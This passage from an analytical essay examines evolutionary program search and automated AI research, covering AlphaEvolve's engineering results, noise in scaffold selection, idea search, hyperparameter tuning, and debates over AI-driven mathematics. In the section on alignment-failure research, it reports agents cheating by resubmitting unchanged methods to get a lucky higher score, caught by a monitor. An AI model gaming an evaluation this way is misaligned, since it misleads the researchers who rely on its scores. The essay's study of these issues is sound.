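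The 67-problem study contains two small signs that AI systems can help with the setup. A literature-search system based on Gemini 2.5 suggested the problem of difference bases, although people had to find the code that led to the record. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve exposed a mistake in the researchers' analysis. They thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made an inequality true, but AlphaEvolve couldn't rule out some of the pairs they expected to fail. They had overlooked a consequence of requiring the roots to add up to zero. They then conjectured two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

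A direct test would give a model only the original definition of the uncertainty inequality and let it choose which functions to search. A fixed program, written by people and using exact arithmetic, would calculate the bound from that definition. The model could then propose any formulation without making the bound invalid, since a poor choice would only produce a weaker bound. Letting the model write the final evaluator too would be riskier, because a mistake there, like the one in the triangle problem, could make a bad solution look like a record.

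## What happens when the method is applied to AI research?

Some parts of AI development suit evolutionary program search because a computer can score each candidate program. For example, it can time a piece of training code, or train a small model and measure its errors.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

Novikov and colleagues describe four uses of AlphaEvolve on Google's own computing systems. All the figures are the company's own:

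| What AlphaEvolve changed | Score | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | performance in a simulated data centre | the rule already in use | recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Rule for dividing up matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | running time on Google's AI chips (TPUs) | a rule designed by experts | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
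| Code for attention, a core step in language models | running time | code the compiler had already optimized | 32% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | area and power | an already highly optimized design | removed unnecessary bits |

The job rule solves a version of bin packing with two resources. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if most of its processors are idle. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine the priority

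−(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*).

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when *c* = *m*, so the rule favours machines where the job uses both resources evenly. If a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory, a machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free gets a priority of −3. A machine with 8 processors and 5 GB free gets about −4.6, because the job would leave it with 6 processors but only 1 GB.

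Google tested this rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. FunSearch's packing rules did badly on unfamiliar item sizes, but this rule only has to work for the jobs in Google's data centres.

For the matrix multiplication rule, the search used half of the collected matrix sizes and Google tested the result on the other half. The two percentages in the table imply that this code took up only about 4% to 5% of Gemini's training time, so no speedup could have saved more than that. The search also replaced months of engineering work with days of automated experiments.

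The circuit change was less important than it may sound, since other design software independently found the same redundancy later in the process. All four changes are useful engineering that reduces the resources needed for the same calculations, but none affects what a model learns or offers a better way to train it.

In a May 2026 post, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It had also taken two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory). Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used it to train and run its models of atomic forces about four times as fast.

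The post presents these as AlphaEvolve's most significant results and includes no failures. It also gives few details about the baselines, and a doubling of speed may be partly due to slow original code. Neither the post nor the earlier paper compares AlphaEvolve with random edits or ordinary tuning on these tasks, so the results don't show how much the language model contributed.

### How noise selects lucky agent designs

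An agent design, or scaffold, is a program that decides how to call a language model and combine its answers. Gideoni and colleagues tested searches for scaffolds that answer questions from AIME, a US mathematics competition. They scored each scaffold by its accuracy on the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts at each, and used the 2025 questions for the final test. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions.

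Researchers compared two evolutionary systems, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, with 50 independently sampled scaffolds. The baseline was a majority vote, meaning the most common of five or ten answers the model gave to the same question.

Every scaffold the searches selected did worse than majority voting on the 2025 questions. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 points from 2024 to 2025, compared with about 5 points for majority voting. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the scaffolds ten times instead of three, the high 2024 scores shrank. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the independently sampled one.

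Luck can explain most of this. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 attempts per question to reduce the standard deviation of a five-vote scaffold's accuracy to 0.5 points, so with three attempts it is at least 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the best score would be about 5 points too high. The 2025 questions were apparently about 5 points harder, so the winner's accuracy would drop by about 10 points in total.

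If the scaffolds do differ, the highest score reflects both quality and luck. When the scaffolds' true accuracies vary as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. Evolution can make this worse, because a lucky scaffold keeps its high score and may become a parent many times. Cap sets don't have this problem, since a computer gets the same count every time.

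Evaluating every scaffold 60 times would cost more than 20 times as much, so Gideoni and colleagues re-evaluated only the best 20%. This improved independent sampling, but only enough to find a scaffold about as good as a majority vote of ten, which needs no search. They didn't apply this fix to the evolutionary systems, which might also have improved.

### Research ideas as experiments

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies evolutionary search to ideas for training language models. A model describes an idea in words and writes the code for it, and the system runs the experiment. Each search had ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. Some ideas had to combine earlier ones that beat the baseline, while others had to differ from a sample of earlier ones.

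The search had two tasks. The post-training task was to improve on GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, for teaching mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The pre-training task was to train a small model from scratch to a set level of error as quickly as possible.

| Task | Baseline | Search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, accuracy ↑ | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
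| Pre-training, minutes ↓ | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human results are the best student entry in a Stanford course and the record on a public leaderboard. The lead over the student is too small to mean much. The accuracies of individual ideas are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 questions, so the lead would be three questions. The search also chose its winner from hundreds of ideas by their scores on those same questions. But luck can't plausibly explain the 21-point gain over the baseline. In pre-training, the human record is still about nine times as fast.

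Si and colleagues had a language model sort the ideas to see whether the gains came from tuning. Ideas counted as tuning if they only changed existing settings, and as "algorithmic" if they needed new code. The pre-training figures below are the error after a fixed 25 minutes; the baseline's error was 3.255.

| Task | Model | Share of ideas that were tuning | Best tuning idea | Best algorithmic idea |
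|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training ↑ | GPT-5 | 5.0% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Post-training ↑ | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Post-training ↑ | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Pre-training ↓ | GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Pre-training ↓ | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Pre-training ↓ | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | 3.147 | 3.141 |

The best post-training result came from tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler learning rule, apparently one the code already offered as a setting, worked better than GRPO's. It then tuned the other settings to suit that rule.

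In pre-training, Claude Opus 4.5's best idea combined wider layers, extra connections that skip four or eight layers, and averaging the model's weights over time. It also included finely tuned values, such as a learning rate of 0.00168 and a warm-up of 173 steps. The techniques are all familiar, so only the combination was new. Opus's best tuning idea did almost as well, although it may have built on earlier algorithmic changes.

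Evolution beat independent sampling in a comparison that covered only one model, GPT-5, and one task, pre-training. The two methods did about equally well over the first 80 ideas, but evolution was clearly ahead after 160 and 240. Over the full ten rounds, only Opus kept improving, while GPT-5 and Sonnet stalled early.

Si and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on the scores of its own ideas. The average score rose but the best score didn't, because the model learned to repeat safe ideas. Two simple changes made up 51 of its 128 ideas for pre-training at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. TTT-Discover's weighting, which favours the best answer in a group, is meant to avoid this problem.

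### Language models against ordinary tuning software

If much of the gain comes from tuning, conventional tuning software might do as well. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which a language-model agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. Each edit starts from the best version so far, so autoresearch is a very simple evolutionary program search with a single parent.

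Every trial trained a network of about 50 million parameters for five minutes, and each method had three runs with 24 hours of training each. The score is the number of bits the network uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The conventional methods could change only 14 settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. A script extracted the settings from the code, and people chose the range for each.

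| Method | What it could change | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | – | 0.991 | – |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | the training code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | the training code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
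| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

CMA-ES and TPE are the conventional methods. CMA-ES samples settings from a normal distribution, which it shifts and reshapes towards the settings that scored well. TPE estimates which values are more common in good trials than in bad ones, and tries those.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the code-editing agent falls short of the best conventional method. With Opus 4.6 the gap was only 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between runs, so the result is a draw. But the agent was free to write any training code and still did no better than software that adjusts 14 settings. The 24-hour limit also excludes the time the language models took to respond, so the agent would look worse if that time were counted.

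Some language models also failed to learn from crashes. LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how well settings will do, ran out of memory in 48% of its trials even though it had access to earlier failures. The rate was 56% for random search and 11% for TPE.

The best result came from a hybrid in which the language model receives information from CMA-ES's search and may replace the CMA-ES proposal in 30% of trials. In one example, the model changed one batch size from 61 to 64 and another from 133,143 to 131,072. Both new values are powers of two, which suit the hardware. The model supplied this prior knowledge, which is not built into CMA-ES.

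The value of that knowledge is harder to measure. In one run, a Qwen model proposed 32% of trials but produced only 25% of improvements, so CMA-ES improved the score more often per trial. When the two Qwen models controlled 80% of trials, the hybrid did worse than CMA-ES alone. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model controlling only 10% of trials, the hybrid scored 0.9744, close to the result with Opus 4.6. That figure comes from two runs, but it suggests that the hybrid's gain may not depend on a strong model.

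### Agents that reduce alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to develop training methods against ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models. These include deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes and receive a score.

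In AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure chooses the parent programs and the model writes an edit. Chen and colleagues' agents chose for themselves what to build on, and they could read a literature survey, search the web, copy code from one another and keep notes on past attempts. They still improved methods by running them and building on those that scored well, so a score guided their work as closely as in evolutionary search.

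The score combined three to five public benchmarks. On each, it measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

Going from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which a low result on any one benchmark reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Fractions of 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.26 but a geometric mean of 0.1. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

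For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the improvement was not just luck or overfitting to the benchmarks used for scoring.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers, who had up to eight hours, couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, against roughly four human ideas for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

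The agents mostly adapted published methods. Of their proposals for making a model less likely to agree with false beliefs, 98% trained the model on its own better answers, which builds on earlier work. Of their proposals for reducing power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference, but all of them had already read a survey of human research.

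Noise affected this search too. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One resubmission reached the top three for its behaviour, but none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

### Research without a score to climb

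Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no automatic measure of success. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble those a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional computing. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

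The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on data tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

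Each agent developed one paper instead of selecting among many candidates, so this was not evolutionary search. The closest thing to a score was feedback from AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Evolutionary search automatically drops a weak approach when another scores higher, whereas these agents had to recognize failure themselves, and neither fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours.

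Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

Claude Opus 4.8 did well in Chen and colleagues' study and badly in Kirgis and colleagues', so a reliable score may explain much of the difference. But the studies also set different standards. Chen and colleagues' agents could succeed by adapting a known method until it worked, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to produce original research worth publishing. Having conference reviewers grade the best methods from Chen and colleagues' study for originality could separate the two explanations.

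## What follows for fully automated researchers?

An automated researcher would choose its own questions, find methods and evaluate the results without human direction. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve only find methods, since people choose the question and write the code that evaluates the answers. How far these two systems are from automated researchers depends on which part of research is hardest to automate, and there are four competing arguments about that.

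### Discovery without a faculty of insight

1. Evolutionary program search has made discoveries using only inherited human knowledge and a score to select by.
2. The rest of research can rely on the same two things.
3. Therefore, an automated researcher needs no separate faculty of insight.

If Donald Campbell was right about blind variation, people have no such faculty either.

The argument applies only where proposals can be scored accurately with little time and money. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is an improvement and a lab tests one at a time. If each experiment takes five minutes, the lab waits 83 hours on average for an improvement. If each takes a month, it waits 83 years. Running many experiments at once shortens the wait, but the lab still has to pay for just as many.

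Scores in mathematics are unusually faithful because Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer check every step. But a Lean proof shows only that a statement is true. It doesn't show that the result is new or that the question matters, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

Lean proofs can also be very long. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. This was mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

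A valid Lean proof may not match the paper it comes with. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

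Models may learn to judge work that no program can score, but a verdict alone isn't enough to guide a search. Selection also requires judging which of two failures is more promising. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, repeated rejections by an AI reviewer didn't lead the agents to a better approach.

### A stock of past ideas

1. A language model's ideas come from human text.
2. Selecting and recombining existing ideas can't produce a fundamentally new approach.
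3. Therefore, such systems can refine and recombine, but they can't found new approaches.

Sutton's argument against building in human knowledge is close to this view. Georgiev and colleagues express a narrower version of it in their doubts about using AlphaEvolve where new insights are needed.

One reply is that people also inherit most of what they know. If recombining inherited ideas could never produce a new approach, mathematicians who learned their subject from books couldn't produce one either, unless they add something that models lack. Anyone who defends the argument has to say what mathematicians add.

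Another reply is that the stock can grow. When an evaluator confirms a result that no person had found, developers can train the next model on it, and some of the systems described earlier already update a model's weights during a search. This works only for results that an evaluator can check, so it has the same limit as the argument based on faithful scores that take little compute.

Recent evidence from mathematics is mixed. After OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one mathematician credited AI with "original ingenious ideas", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed. OpenAI says the disproof has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. If others can use its method on different problems, that would be a good sign that the model did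 more than tidy up known ideas.

OpenAI made that remark in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a post from the summer of 2026 about results by Astra, then its next major model. It first said that no one had made progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. We would expect this from a system that recombines existing ideas, but a person who combined the same ideas and cited them properly would still get credit for a discovery.

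### Who chooses and formulates the question?

1. The formulation of a problem largely determines what a search can find.
2. People still supply the formulations.
3. Therefore, the decisive step in research is not automated.

The experiments by Gideoni and colleagues support the first claim, since extra polynomials in the uncertainty inequality helped far more than a change of search method. The second claim is about current practice, and the best information on it comes from AI companies' reports about their own research.

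OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. People also set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

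OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision about what to study next may take one sentence, while the code to study it takes thousands of lines. Agent time is a similarly poor measure of output, since an agent can spend a day on a failed approach.

Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, in the same month. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development at the company, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, the AI would also have to identify the problem and decide what work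 it requires, and Anthropic found no area where Claude does this.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and how it framed the questions.

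Even if both companies' figures are right, research could speed up a lot while people keep the decisive step. Suppose choosing questions and judging results takes up 10% of a project, and agents do everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes 10% + 9% = 19% of the original time, so it is about five times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only ten times as fast. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to become the main bottleneck.

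Models may already be formulating some research problems themselves. Several mathematicians suspect that an OpenAI model posed some of the problems it solved in October, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The company also aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions.

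Posing a question is much easier than posing a good one. Willison (2026), on his blog, quotes Terence Tao's complaint that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it. If so, an expert's interest in a problem is valuable information, perhaps because it shows that the problem is worthwhile and ready to be solved. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies risk closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, new questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

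### Direct reasoning on open problems

1. Evolutionary program search is useful because a model can rarely solve a hard problem in one attempt.
2. Newer models solve open problems by reasoning directly, without a population of programs.
3. Therefore, evolutionary program search may be a passing device.

The most transparent test of direct reasoning is FrontierMath Erdős, which the research organization Epoch AI launched in September 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of problems posed by Erdős, selected 68 that were open in August and that he considered difficult and significant. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that earlier AI successes fell short of a systematic study, so they gave every model the same problems and budget.

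Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent's setup. Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
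|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All 172 attempts on the other problems failed. If every problem were equally hard and luck decided the outcome, the 14 successes would not fall on just five problems. More tries alone probably don't explain the three additional solutions, because every successful attempt on those problems cost more than the original $300 limit. The larger budgets probably mattered more, although the changes in setup may also have helped. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

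Others soon solved more of the problems. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts cover 372 families of results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model apparently made progress on roughly one in eleven. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt.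 The Navier–Stokes solution, however, took a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

Mathematicians have checked only part of this work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the three were withdrawn because of errors. Techno-Science traces the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof, and says OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by then. Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician whose factorization code AlphaEvolve used, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

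It is even harder to verify how the model found the results. OpenAI published summaries of its reasoning for only ten families and did not release the prompts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland thinks people should treat the claims about one agent and one prompt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate its results. He also wants OpenAI to list the problems the model failed to solve. Willison (2026) had noticed a similar gap in the Astra results, where OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had tried at that price.

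OpenAI claimed three more results on October 26:

- a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line segment in every direction, in any number of dimensions;
- a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving certain logic puzzles takes time that grows exponentially with their size;
- a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is mathematically sound.

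OpenAI released the first two proofs and says it formalized each in Lean the day after a model produced it, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). Independent experts still had to check them. The 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof remains private while a committee of five physicists examines it. If the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds up, it will be hard to argue that the model was repeating human opinion, since experts had long assumed the hypothesis was true.

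These results make it likely that strong models can solve some open problems without an evolutionary search, but they still involved selection. Epoch AI's agent can write a proof, run it through Lean, read the errors and try again for up to 72 hours. It can also delegate work to other agents and keep notes. It repeatedly proposes and checks proofs within a single attempt, but without a database of programs like FunSearch's. OpenAI also selected among problems by posing thousands and publishing the ones on which the model made progress.

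Direct reasoning and evolutionary search also suit different kinds of score. A complete proof either passes Lean or fails, so evolutionary search can't select for partial progress unless someone finds a way to score partial proofs. A reasoning model can assess its own progress without such a score. Packings, cap sets and running times have graded scores, so evolutionary search can build on every small gain. When AlphaEvolve writes programs for Google's chips, the goal is a faster program rather than a final answer. Direct reasoning may therefore replace evolution for proofs well before it does for engineering.

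### Tests that would separate the arguments

The most direct test of originality would be to train a model only on text from before a known discovery, then see whether a search using that model finds it. Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying 2×2 matrices is a possible target. It uses seven products, each described by four coefficients for each input matrix and four for the result, or 84 coefficients in all. If each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁸⁴ (about 10⁴⁰) combinations, far too many to enumerate.

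If a model trained on text from before 1969 found Strassen's method and random edits under the same selection didn't, the older knowledge would have been enough. The claim that recombination can't produce new approaches would then look much weaker, unless its defenders called Strassen's method a recombination too. A failure would be harder to interpret. There is much less text from before 1969, and hardly any of it is computer code, so the model might fail because it can't program well.

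The wording of the task could also reveal the answer. Asking for a method with seven multiplications implies that one exists, and in the Nikodym experiment, giving a target made a large difference by itself. A second version could ask only for a faster way to multiply large matrices, so that the model would have to work out that it should look for a better method for small ones. Success with only the first wording would support the argument that formulating the problem is the decisive step.

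FrontierMath Erdős instead uses problems that were still unsolved. The latest published knowledge cut-off of any model Epoch AI had evaluated by October 29 was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. The models also had no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Astra therefore can't have recalled a finished proof. But it may have learned nearly all the mathematics known in 2026, and its solutions could have been only a small step beyond that. Experts would have to trace the ideas in each proof to judge how large the step was.

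The First Proof challenge could make such tracing easier. Experts contributed ten research-level problems, at least two of which had been open for years before the contributors solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. The contributors could compare a model's proof with their own and judge whether it uses the same idea, a different known one, or one they can't find in earlier work.

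To test whether models can choose questions, researchers could mix questions from models with questions from mathematicians and have other experts rank them without knowing the source of each. Since experts may misjudge which questions will be fruitful, the researchers could check a few years later which ones had led to further work. OpenAI could provide some evidence now by disclosing who or what posed each of its 4,000 problems.

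Comparing direct reasoning with evolution requires equal budgets, which Epoch AI's additional attempts did not have. An experimenter could spend $3,000 per problem on the same model in each of three ways: one long attempt, ten separate $300 attempts, or ten rounds that each start from the best work so far. For proofs, the third method would need a score for unfinished work, such as the number of steps in an outline that Lean already accepts. That score could mislead the search, because one missing step may contain almost all the difficulty. The experiment should therefore also include problems with a graded score, such as cap sets under a changed rule. If the single long attempt did best on those too, there would be little reason to keep the evolutionary loop.
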